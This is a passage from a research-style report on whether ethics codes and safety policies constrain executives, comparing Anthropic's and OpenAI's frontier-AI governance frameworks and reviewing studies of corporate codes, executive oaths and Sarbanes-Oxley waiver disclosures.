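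The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who would lose the decision if the argument played a major role, but the policy also has that officer make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", including on this clause. The two could avoid the veto by claiming instead that the danger is low in absolute terms. That claim would have to withstand the internal criticism, and at least 200 employees would see it in the unredacted report, so the two would be taking some risk. But employees who think the claim is wrong can't insist on a vote.

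Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each new model. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model, but the policy does not specify whether the board and the Trust must approve this shorter document. An executive could read the approval rule narrowly and launch between reports without asking for approval, or read it broadly and ask first.

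The chief executive and the officer make the final determination together, and the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. This suggests that either could block the other. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify who appoints or removes them. If the chief executive can, the officer's power to refuse is much weaker than it appears on paper.

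### Promises that depend on leaders' judgment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research center, says the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current version's commitments to delay are narrower and depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can largely automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A similar duty applies if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

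These are real restrictions on strategic decisions, and Anthropic states them as things it "will" do. But the conditions are demanding, and Anthropic itself judges whether they hold. Under the commitment for a company in the lead, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A chief executive who feared a secret rival project could sincerely believe, on thin evidence, that the company had lost that lead, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that this was wrong.

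Other parts of the policy are closer to the statements of intent that Bondy and colleagues found in companies' documents for outsiders. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, but it describes them as public targets and "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because the company failed to reach it. Missing a goal does not break the policy, but it may embarrass the company, and the arrangement is supposed to work through that embarrassment.

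Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research limit the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using those models inside the company. Otherwise, someone with full access could use an unrestricted model for their own ends. This is only a recommendation to the industry. In its plans for itself, Anthropic promises to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders, but it does not single out the chief executive.

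### Interpretation, complaints and amendments

The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves releases, checks major contracts against it, monitors whether it has enough resources, and receives reports of possible breaches. Combining these jobs has practical advantages, since the officer knows the subject and can act quickly. But an employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy may be complaining about the person who has the authority to interpret it.

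Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Employees can choose among several recipients for a complaint, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate complaints and protect the people who make them. If a complaint proves justified and involves a material safety risk, the company promises to tell the board promptly and "may" also tell the public.

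The policy has no matching sentence for complaints about the chief executive. A separate policy on reporting and retaliation may cover this. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that it had expanded the reporting channels in that document and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally could help because the rules depend so heavily on judgment that many employees will be unsure whether they have seen a breach or just a decision they dislike.

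Outsiders have a growing but advisory role. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, which may be public or private. A full outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and also omits so much that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition, so the chief executive can't prevent a review by calling the omissions minor. Reviewers receive the report around the time the board does, after the two leaders have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Their comments will therefore often come too late to stop a decision, though they can still embarrass the company over it.

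About once a year, another outside party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limits the check to procedure, so it would probably catch a failure to send the board a required report, but it would not catch a poor decision that went through the right steps.

Anthropic has also taken steps beyond the policy. Amodei writes that the company committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, and that it hopes to formalize its further voluntary steps over time. Formal status affects leaders' freedom because the company can end a voluntary practice without amending any document, unless a contract protects the practice.

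The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto amendments, which is a little odd because it can veto releases that rest on marginal risk. As the clause is worded, a board that wanted to proceed without the Trust's approval could first amend the requirement for it. Anthropic must publish any amendment by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so the board could not do this secretly.

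Board approval doesn't seem to make amendments slow. Anthropic issued four revisions between early April and early July 2026. The last, in July, reduced the group guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, which is plausible, but the change also means fewer people can compare the leaders' reasoning with all of the evidence. The same revision also tightened a restraint on leaders, because it started requiring public notice of omissions from reports.

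### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and contains the "Critical" level that the model Astra reached. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for most details of who approves a release.

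Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But the rule does not specify who decides what is acceptable. The company bases its written justification on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate", which leaves the final decision to somebody else.

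OpenAI defines some dangers more precisely than Anthropic does. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also divides model capabilities into tiers and describes each with examples. This precision leaves fewer of the gaps that Krawiec warned about. But OpenAI says it also relies on "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence when it finds that a model has reached a threshold. In the one example it gives of using that judgment cautiously, it treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

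The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and the executive leadership, among others, can propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework. Anthropic's policy mentions only the chief executive and the officer. A safety specialist at OpenAI can therefore formally propose a stricter rule without first persuading the chief executive to sponsor it. The company's lawyers run the process and determine which updates are required. OpenAI then presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Although the section is headed "Update and approval process", it does not require the committee to approve anything.

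| Question | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No named person; details are in the Preparedness Framework |
| Who outside management must approve? | The board and the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named in this document |
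| Who interprets the rules? | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; lawyers determine which updates are required |
| Who can amend them? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Several officers can propose; the lawyers run the process and a board committee oversees material changes |
| When does the public learn of an amendment? | By the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material change |
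| Who hears a complaint about a leader? | Several recipients, including a director if it concerns the officer | No procedure in this document |

The small difference in publication dates matters in practice. OpenAI could loosen a rule, release a model under the new wording and publish the amendment several weeks later, too late for employees, customers and regulators to object to the release. At Anthropic, critics get some notice if the company waits a few days before acting on a new rule, but the policy doesn't require it to wait.

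OpenAI also reviews the governance framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the framework as the European code of practice requires, it must draw up a plan to fix this and update the framework "as appropriate". An update might close a loophole that allowed the breach, or change a rule that the company found hard to follow, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its testing interval.

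### Who appoints the people who can say no

A right to refuse means little if the person being refused controls the holder's job. Anthropic's founders recognized a version of this problem. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form gives directors no incentive to consider the public and leaves them accountable only to stockholders. The company therefore created the Trust to choose some of the directors.

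Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the resulting five classes of stock.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, among others | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
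| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| Class F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' single Class F share gives them more votes than all other stockholders combined on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Public investors therefore can't vote out the company's leaders. This weakens the pressure that Armour and colleagues worried about, since shareholders who want faster growth can't replace cautious managers, but it also prevents shareholders from replacing reckless ones.

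The new investors include suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on November 20. A supplier that owns stock benefits from rapid expansion through both its sales and its shares. The founders' majority limits how much such an investor can demand by voting, but a supplier that also provides equipment and financing can apply pressure in other ways.

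The Trust is the main body that could restrain the founders. Anthropic describes the trustees in its prospectus as financially disinterested, so a profitable release should not enrich them. The chief executive does not appoint them. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The Trust chooses a majority of the directors, and the directors approve amendments to the safety policy, so the chief executive would normally have to persuade people with independent authority before weakening the policy. Few ordinary codes of conduct have this kind of protection.

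The majority was less solid in practice. According to loops, the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the share sale. The Trust had the right to fill four, common stockholders two and preferred stockholders one. But one of the Trust's seats was empty, which left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The chief executive could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on the policy that restrains the chief executive. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

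The company rewrote its stock structure for the share sale, so the tie-breaking rule may have changed. But under the prospectus, the Trust is entitled to a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That number includes empty seats, so the same problem could return whenever the Trust leaves a seat vacant.

It is also uncertain how secure the Trust's own position is. The agreement that governs it is not public, but loops presumes that a large majority of stockholders can dissolve the Trust, reasoning that a mechanism for overriding it must exist somewhere and the company's certificate of incorporation contains none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz also predicts that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left, and describes it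 as suited more to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

If Mowshowitz is right about the power to overrule, the founders would need employees' support in a serious dispute with the Trust. Many employees joined because of the company's stated mission, and some would probably refuse to help weaken a safety rule. But those who own stock would lose money if a rival overtook the company. It is hard to predict which motive would be stronger. That may depend on how much employees know about the dispute, which is another reason the number of people who see full risk reports matters.

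OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Its members therefore owe their seats to an organization with a charitable purpose rather than to investors who want a quick release, which is a promising source of independence. But OpenAI gives the committee only a right to see material changes to the governance framework, and a well-chosen overseer with few formal powers may accomplish less than an ordinary board that can vote an amendment down. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees severe risks for European purposes, has a defined legal role, but parent companies normally appoint their subsidiaries' directors, and those directors are unlikely to overrule the executives who run the parent.

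## Experiments and surveys with managers and executives

A rule restrains a leader only if the leader would have acted differently without it. To test this, researchers have run many experiments that give a code to some people and not to others and compare their choices, and many surveys of people who work with and without codes. Few of these studies have involved the people who run companies.

*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies published before 2004, which means it puts their results on a common scale and averages them. The samples were professionals in 81 percent of the studies, students in 13.5 percent, and a mix of the two in the rest. Few samples consisted of executives, and the most common field among the professionals was marketing and sales. One experiment combined 12 executives with 84 business students.

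Just over half of the studies focused on acts against society, such as price-fixing, bribery or pollution, and only 8 percent dealt solely with acts against the company. This research therefore covers conduct on behalf of the firm fairly well. Its main gap is in the rank of the people studied.

On average, people with a code reported better behavior than people without one, by 0.20 standard deviations. That means about 58 percent of people with a code behave better than the average person without one. The effect on ethical judgments was similar, at 0.19. But 86.5 percent of the studies relied on people's reports of conduct. The three results from laboratory or role-playing experiments averaged an effect on behavior of only 0.11, which Schell-Busey could not distinguish from zero.

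Studies that assigned codes at random found an average effect on judgments of 0.49, larger than the other studies found. So reading a code may change what people call wrong more easily than what they do, although each of these averages comes from only three results.

One study in the meta-analysis, by Stohs and Brannick, is especially relevant to leaders' decisions. It surveyed 348 managers in Ireland and found that codes affected their judgments of unfair pricing and delayed payments, but not of pollution, tax evasion or selling unsafe products. Perhaps nearly all managers already condemn selling unsafe products, which would leave a code little to add. Even so, the result does not support the idea that an ordinary code makes managers more careful about outsiders' safety.

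### Executives who could falsify the accounts

*What's wrong with the treadway commission report?* (Brief, Dukerich and colleagues, 1996) reports the most direct test with senior people. In three studies, executives and controllers (the officers who run a company's accounting) responded to hypothetical situations in which they could misreport the company's finances. Many chose to misreport them. Neither codes of conduct, participants' personal values, nor the combination of the two significantly affected their choices.

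Schell-Busey describes an in-basket exercise that Brief and colleagues used. Participants receive a description of a company, a role in it and a pile of memos to deal with in a limited time. The opportunity for fraud is one decision among many routine ones, so participants are less likely to guess the purpose of the study and behave better than they otherwise would. Some participants received a code and others did not. Brief and colleagues also tried a more specific code, which worked no better than a general one. This is discouraging, because real codes give their most concrete guidance on financial reporting.

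Schell-Busey calculated separate effects for the top executives and the controllers. These average 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.22 to 0.26. The experiments therefore make a large benefit unlikely, but their lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out the modest benefit of 0.20 that Schell-Busey found across all the studies of individual behavior.

An older experiment with students had a different result. Hegarty and Sims asked 91 business graduate students to play a regional sales manager who could pay kickbacks to win business. Students who learned that the company had an ethics code behaved more ethically. Both experiments concerned conduct on behalf of the firm, so that can't explain the different results. Experienced executives may have learned to discount codes, or students may be more likely to treat a code as an instruction from the experimenter.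 The tasks also differed, so rank may not explain the whole difference.

Executives who misreport in an exercise neither risk prosecution nor earn a bonus, so the share who cheat on paper is a poor guide to how many would cheat at work. Comparing people with and without a code is more useful, because both groups face the same artificial situation. But a code for an imaginary company comes without training, colleagues or any threat of dismissal. Brief and colleagues tested only the text of a code, and a whole compliance program might work better.

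### Promising in public to follow the code

A code may work better if leaders must personally promise to follow it. Davidson and Stevens (2013) tested this with an investment game in *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* All 124 players, including those playing managers, were students.

In each round, the investor received between $5 and $13 and decided how much to send to the manager. The manager received triple the amount sent and chose how much to return, with no penalty for keeping everything. If an investor sent $4, for example, the manager received $12 and had to return $4 for the investor to break even. Players stayed anonymous and changed partners after each of the nine rounds, so managers had no reputation to protect.

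One group played without a code. Before each round, managers in a second group read a short code that called on them to act with "fairness, honesty, and integrity". Managers in a third group read the same code and chose whether to certify electronically that they would follow it. Investors learned of that choice before deciding how much to send.

| Group | Managers | Share of investment returned, all rounds | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 6–9 | Share of their money that investors sent |
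|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 22 | 63.5% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 36.9% |
| Code alone | 19 | 59.5% | 74.7% | 41.8% | 31.7% |
| Code with certification | 21 | 89.3% | 100.3% | 80.5% | 49.6% |

The code alone did not improve the managers' behavior overall. It may have done some harm, because investors seem to have expected better treatment, not received it and sent less money in later rounds. With certification, managers returned about 0.4 standard deviations more than managers without a code, roughly twice the average effect on behavior in Schell-Busey's meta-analysis. On average, they still returned less than investors had sent and kept most of the tripled money.

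Davidson and Stevens explain the result with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms. In this theory, many people follow a norm only if they know it applies, believe that enough others follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it too. Managers can learn from a code that a norm applies. By certifying the code, they also give their word, so the separate norm of keeping promises applies too. In a questionnaire after the game, among managers, only those in the certification group tended to agree that returning nothing would have been unethical, whereas investors in all three groups thought so.

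The choice to certify also gave investors information. Managers declined to certify six times, returning nothing in five cases and 10 cents in the other. Refusing to certify was therefore a strong sign that a manager would return little or nothing, although certifying did not guarantee that a manager would return money.

The result is less certain than its very small p-values suggest. The main statistical tests treated every decision as independent, but only 21 managers made the 167 decisions in the certification group, and the same person's decisions tend to be similar. The managers also signed again before every round, whereas an executive who signs a code once a year may have forgotten the promise by the time they face a difficult decision.

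The Journal of Accountancy overstated the similarity when it said the results should generalize because the players' incentives mirrored those of real managers and investors. Players earned about $21 on average, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. But Davidson and Stevens point out that real managers are seldom anonymous and usually face some sanction, so a promise might constrain them more than it did the students.

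A bigger problem with applying the result to strategic decisions is that a manager who kept the money took it from the investor who had received the promise, which resembles conduct against the firm. An early product release may instead benefit investors at outsiders' expense. The experiment doesn't show whether certification works when the person who receives the promise would be happy to see it broken.

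### An oath for real finance chiefs

Better evidence on this point comes from the Netherlands, where accountants had to start swearing an integrity oath. The oath was meant for auditors, but finance chiefs at some companies had to swear it too because they had accounting qualifications. *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) compares changes in financial reporting at these companies with changes at companies whose finance chiefs did not have to swear. The oath added no new ethical requirements or legal penalties, so any effect should have come from the promise itself.

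*Financial Integrity Oaths Reduce Corporate Corruption* (Rady School of Management, 2023) reports that companies whose finance chiefs swore such an oath did less earnings management, the practice of steering reported profits toward a desired figure. Companies can do this through convenient accounting estimates or through real business decisions, such as postponing research spending until the next quarter. The oath reduced both kinds. The second is particularly interesting because postponing research is usually legal and is closer to a strategic decision than falsifying an invoice is.

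This study improves on the game because the subjects were real executives and the researchers judged them by their companies' accounts instead of their answers. Its main assumption is that companies with accountants as finance chiefs would otherwise have changed in the same way as other companies. That could be wrong if, for example, other pressures on accountants grew at the same time.

The Dutch result seems to conflict with that of Brief and colleagues, who also studied financial reporting by senior people but found no benefit from codes. The most likely explanation is that the Dutch executives made a personal promise, while the executives in the experiment only received a document. Davidson and Stevens found the same contrast among students. The oath was also set by a profession, so the finance chief's company could not amend it.

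Some companies already ask their leaders to sign a code. Davidson and Stevens cite a survey in which 31 percent of codes included signatures by upper management, and they reproduce a code that Starbucks wrote for its chief executive and finance leaders to sign. The Starbucks code's requirements include honest disclosure, handling conflicts of interest and obeying the law. Like most early codes, it has no specific rule about legal product launches that endanger outsiders.

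### Whose pressure makes executives use a code

An experiment can show what happens when a code lands on an executive's desk, but real executives may leave theirs in the drawer. Stevens, Steensma and colleagues (2005), in *Symbolic or substantive document?*, therefore asked when leaders actually use codes in strategic decisions. They surveyed 302 senior financial executives, such as chief financial officers and vice presidents of finance. (The lead researcher, John Stevens, is a different person from Douglas Stevens of the investment game and Betsy Stevens, who wrote the 1994 review of code studies.)

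Stevens and colleagues interviewed the executives by telephone, and all the executives worked at companies with formal codes, according to a press release on Newswise. They asked how far the executives built the code into their strategic decisions and what might have encouraged them to do so. The researchers relied on the executives' own accounts and did not observe any decisions. An executive who says the code is part of the process may consult it and then do what was planned anyway.

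Executives were more likely to report using the code when they felt pressure to do so from customers, suppliers, shareholders and others the company deals with. Regular training on the code also helped, as did believing that it created an ethical culture inside the company and a good image outside it. Pressure from customers and others had a stronger effect on executives who believed the code improved the company's image. This fits the theory that leaders keep promises partly because breaking them would damage a valuable reputation.

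Pressure from regulators, courts and government bodies had no unique effect, though it may have had an indirect one. If a regulator's criticism alarms shareholders, who then press the finance chief to take the code seriously, the regulator's influence may appear in the analysis as shareholder pressure. The finding also depends on how executives perceived the pressure, and they may prefer to think they are responding to customers rather than to the government.

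Stevens and colleagues doubted that regulatory mandates, such as the American rules on ethics codes for senior financial officers, would do much to restrain executives. They argued that outside pressure often leads to decoupling, in which a company adopts a code but does not apply it in practice. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a code of more than 60 pages, but they saw little evidence that its executives had used it in strategic decisions.

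The Dutch oath was also required from outside the company, but it appears to have changed executives' behavior. The two findings are compatible if the form of the requirement matters. A company can meet a requirement for a code by publishing a document, whereas an oath requires a particular person to say the words. Regulators might therefore influence leaders more by requiring personal promises than by requiring codes, though one national study is weak evidence for this.

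Market pressure is a limited substitute for regulation. Customers and shareholders will press for the parts of a code that protect them, and other people's interests count only if someone with money at stake shares them.

### The view from the top

Executives' opinions of their own companies also call for skepticism. In *It's Lovely at the Top*, Treviño, Weaver and Brown (2008) surveyed randomly chosen senior managers and lower-level employees at three firms and found that the senior managers had a significantly more positive view of their company's ethics. Treviño and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that senior managers identify with the company and want to protect its image and their own, while lower-level employees are more inclined to be cynical.

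The survey doesn't show which group was right. Senior managers may know about investigations and policies that employees never see, and employees may know about shortcuts that nobody mentions to the boss. But if leaders see the company too favorably, even honest ones may think its safeguards are working when they are not. The same bias could have led executives in the survey by Stevens and colleagues to overstate how much they used their codes.

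One way around the problem is to ask employees what they have seen. For *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) surveyed 2,390 American workers at organizations with more than 200 employees. Only 5.5 percent, or about 130 people, were senior managers, and 71 percent were not managers. Kaptein asked how often in the past year they had seen or had first-hand knowledge of various kinds of misconduct by employees or managers, such as making false promises to customers.

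Workers whose companies had codes reported somewhat less misconduct, but the existence of a code explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Management mattered far more. Kaptein asked workers whether their managers set reasonable goals, were good role models, responded properly to misconduct and would never authorize it to meet a target. Workers who rated their local managers one standard deviation higher reported 0.37 standard deviations less misconduct, compared with 0.17 for senior managers. Where workers rated both levels poorly, a code's existence, its content and the way the company communicated it had no detectable effect.

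The effects of senior and local managers are hard to separate because workers who rated one level highly usually rated the other highly too, so these figures don't establish that senior managers matter only half as much. Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009) also found that top managers' ethical leadership affected misconduct in work groups through the supervisors below them. If an executive's good example makes supervisors behave better, an analysis like Kaptein's will attribute much of the improvement to the supervisors.

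The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A worker who has just seen a manager approve a misleading sales pitch will probably not rate that manager as someone who would never authorize misconduct, so the misconduct causes the poor rating rather than the reverse. Kaptein acknowledges this possibility but thinks it unlikely to explain much.

In Schell-Busey's meta-analysis, companies whose top managers had higher ratings for supporting ethics behaved better, with a correlation of 0.23 across five studies. But in an experiment by Simpson that randomly varied top management's support in written scenarios, that support had almost no effect on people's judgments and intentions. Schell-Busey blames the crude measure, since managers in the scenarios either supported ethics or did not, while real support comes in degrees. That may be part of the reason, but the surveys may also overstate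 the effect because workers who see misconduct blame the people in charge.

Kaptein's survey provides very little evidence on whether the code restrains leaders themselves, because it deals with how they affect other people's compliance. Most employees never see how the board decides on an acquisition or a product launch. Kaptein also dropped five of the twenty kinds of misconduct because the answers varied too little. This was statistically sensible, but it tends to remove rare acts, and a leader's worst decisions are likely to be rare.

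### Finance staff under pressure from above

Newer experiments focus more on the people around a leader. In *Reporting Concerns About Earnings Quality*, finance chiefs, controllers and other financial managers reviewed a company's statements, some of which contained warning signs. They noticed these signs and became more concerned about the quality of the earnings. They were more likely to report the problem to the chief executive and, if this did not resolve it, to someone outside the company. Pressure to meet a financial target made them more suspicious of the warning signs.

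This is encouraging, because a chief executive who wants to misstate results normally needs help from the finance department. But the chief executive was imaginary, so respondents did not face the risks that a real finance chief takes by reporting outside the company, such as losing a job and friends.

In *Non-GAAP Reporting Decisions and the Enhanced Fraud Triangle*, Simmons, Hermanson and Popova recruited 92 financial executives from US public companies to study how controllers respond when the finance chief presses them to manipulate "non-GAAP" earnings. These are profit figures that a company calculates in its own way alongside those required by accounting standards. The experiment focused on pressure, opportunity and capability rather than codes.

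Researchers have also looked for ways to get honest answers about real conduct. In an article from Gies College of Business (2025), the accounting researcher Vandenberg explains that researchers have usually avoided asking executives whether they manipulated earnings, since a guilty executive can lie. But executives are often the only people who know, so Vandenberg and two colleagues asked them directly and also used a list experiment, a method previously used to study how many people are atheists.

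In a list experiment, half of the participants see several harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I have manipulated earnings". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10 percent of the executives have probably manipulated earnings, though no individual has had to admit it. Researchers could use this method to study codes by comparing executives who have signed one with executives who have not. They would need a large sample because list experiments give imprecise estimates, but busy executives are hard to recruit.

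## Disclosure records on ethics codes for senior officers

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to strengthen ethics codes for companies' top finance staff. Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to disclose whether they have such a code and to announce when they excuse a senior officer from it. The law is the nearest thing to a large test of codes aimed at leaders, because it covers thousands of companies and creates a public record.

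### What Section 406 requires

Under the U.S. Code, a company may choose not to have a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, but it must disclose whether it has one and, if not, explain why. It must also immediately disclose any change to the code or waiver of it. To qualify, a code has to promote honest conduct (including the "ethical handling" of conflicts of interest), full and accurate financial reports, and compliance with government rules.

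Congress named only the finance chief and the controller or chief accountant. The SEC (2003) added the chief executive, reasoning that a company would hold its chief executive to at least the same standards as its finance staff. It also required codes to promote the internal reporting of violations and accountability for following the code. But it left the specific provisions, the compliance procedures and the penalties to each company. The rule was still in force in this form in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Code of ethics*, the US government's online text of the regulation.

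The SEC originally proposed that codes also promote avoiding conflicts of interest, but dropped this as redundant because codes already had to promote handling conflicts ethically. Handling a conflict isn't quite the same as avoiding it. A finance chief who owns part of a supplier can handle the conflict by telling the board, but can avoid it only by selling the stake.

A company originally had five business days to report a waiver or a substantive amendment. It now has four if it uses Form 8-K, which is for reporting important events between regular financial reports, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023). It can instead post the news on its website if it has told investors in advance that it might. Either way, the deadline is much shorter than OpenAI's self-imposed deadline for publishing material changes to its governance framework.

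Many exceptions fall outside Section 406's reporting requirement. A company need not report that it has excused its head of sales or amended a provision that applies only to directors. A reportable exception must also concern one of the subjects that a qualifying code has to cover. A company that excused its chief executive from an internal policy on product safety could argue that it had nothing to report, provided the exception broke no law.

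### When an approval counts as a waiver

The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. It also recognizes an implicit waiver, which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A company therefore can't avoid disclosure by ignoring a breach.

A company may be able to avoid disclosure through the wording of its code. For example, a finance chief might want to invest in a partnership that will buy property from the company, and the board's audit committee might consider the price fair and agree.

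| What the code provides | What the committee has done | Must the company disclose a waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers may not invest in businesses that deal with the company | Approved a departure from the code | Yes, if the departure is material |
| Officers may make such investments if the audit committee approves | Followed the code | Not if an approval is different from a waiver |
| Officers must handle conflicts of interest ethically | Decided that the officer has complied | Probably not |

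The deal and the directors are the same in every row, but only the first code clearly requires the company to tell investors about it promptly.

An influential committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC in a December 2002 letter that an approval is not a waiver, and asked it to make this clear in the rule (Langevoort, *Placebo Statutes?*, 2010). The SEC adopted the rule without addressing the point. Langevoort suspects that the committee's interpretation then spread quickly among securities lawyers, and knows of no prominent case in which the SEC challenged it.

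Mori (2006), in *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*, calls this interpretation "hypertechnical" and complains that it keeps investors from learning about officers' conflicts in time. Langevoort adds that Mori found one company whose code expressly said that an approval was not a waiver. Mori proposed that companies promptly disclose every approval of a senior officer's conflict, whatever they call it.

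The interpretation gives leaders an easier way around a rule than a waiver or an amendment. Once a company has written an approval procedure into its code, an officer needs only to persuade a few directors, and neither the code nor the public record changes. In the earlier model of a leader who can comply, breach or amend, this makes the rule easier to get around without making punishment more likely.

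Waivers can also be easy to grant. Ryan Specialty's *Transparency & Authenticity*, a section of the insurance group's code, lets the board or its audit committee waive any violation by a director or executive officer "in its discretion". The chief compliance officer can do the same for everyone else. Perkins Coie's *Nasdaq's Rule Change Allows Board Committees to Approve Codes of Conduct Waivers* reports that Nasdaq-listed companies no longer need the full board to approve a waiver for a leader.

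### One waiver among 200 companies

Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2010), in *Placebo Ethics*, looked for waivers disclosed under Section 406 by 200 randomly chosen public companies over five years and found one.

If companies disclose few waivers, their senior officers may rarely have conflicts of interest. To check, Rodrigues and Stegemoller used a separate disclosure rule, which the blog Truth on the Market explains in its commentary on their article. Companies' annual proxy statements to shareholders must list related-party transactions, which are deals with insiders or with people and businesses connected to them. If a proxy statement revealed such a deal with a senior officer, and the company's code forbade it, the company should also have disclosed a waiver.

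Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 instances in which companies appeared to have violated Section 406. In another 70, the company avoided a violation because its code was too weak to forbid the kind of conflict that had led Congress to pass the law. Companies disclosed no waiver in any of these 103 instances, and Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only one instance in which a company did. In passages that Truth on the Market quotes, the two also write that most of the 200 companies' codes did not forbid related-party transactions and that some used "weasel wording" that made a breach hard to identify.

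They then collected every Section 406 waiver that companies had filed with the SEC in the six years after the act passed, and found only 36. That is about six a year, and the SEC put the number of companies filing regular reports at about 17,000 in 2003.

The true number was higher, because Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare, most posted on corporate web sites* reports that companies generally announced waivers on their own sites instead of filing them. The SEC lets a company remove such a notice after 12 months, so some of the 33 apparent violations could be cases in which the company posted a notice and later removed it.

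Rodrigues and Stegemoller also ran event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the rest of the market. If a share falls 3 percent on a day when similar shares fall 1 percent, the extra 2 percentage points may be a response to the news. Investors generally did not react to the waivers. Rodrigues and Stegemoller infer that companies use waivers to disclose harmless matters, and reveal more troubling ones less openly or not at all.

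The inference is plausible, but 36 waivers are too few to detect a small reaction reliably. At least one later waiver also concerned a serious conflict. In September 2010, the fitness-equipment maker Nautilus granted one to its chairman and chief executive, according to the legal publisher CCH (2011). Nautilus was borrowing money by selling notes to buyers that he controlled and had an interest in. The company granted the waiver only to the extent that this "may constitute" a conflict, so it disclosed the arrangement without conceding that its code forbade it.

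Some conflicts may also never reach the board. *From Loyalty to Conflict* (Rodrigues, 2009), an earlier study of company filings, suggested this as an alternative to the theory that companies had weakened their codes. Rodrigues argues that many officers don't know what a conflict of interest is. Walt Disney's finance chief once claimed not to have known that officers breach the duty of loyalty when they put their own interests ahead of the shareholders'. An officer who doesn't recognize a conflict won't ask for a waiver, so a stricter definition of waivers would not help.

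Rodrigues and Stegemoller recommended abolishing the waiver requirement and making companies immediately disclose any related-party transaction with their three top officers, regardless of the company's ethics code. A company could then no longer reduce its duty to disclose by weakening its own code.

### Whether the law made codes weaker

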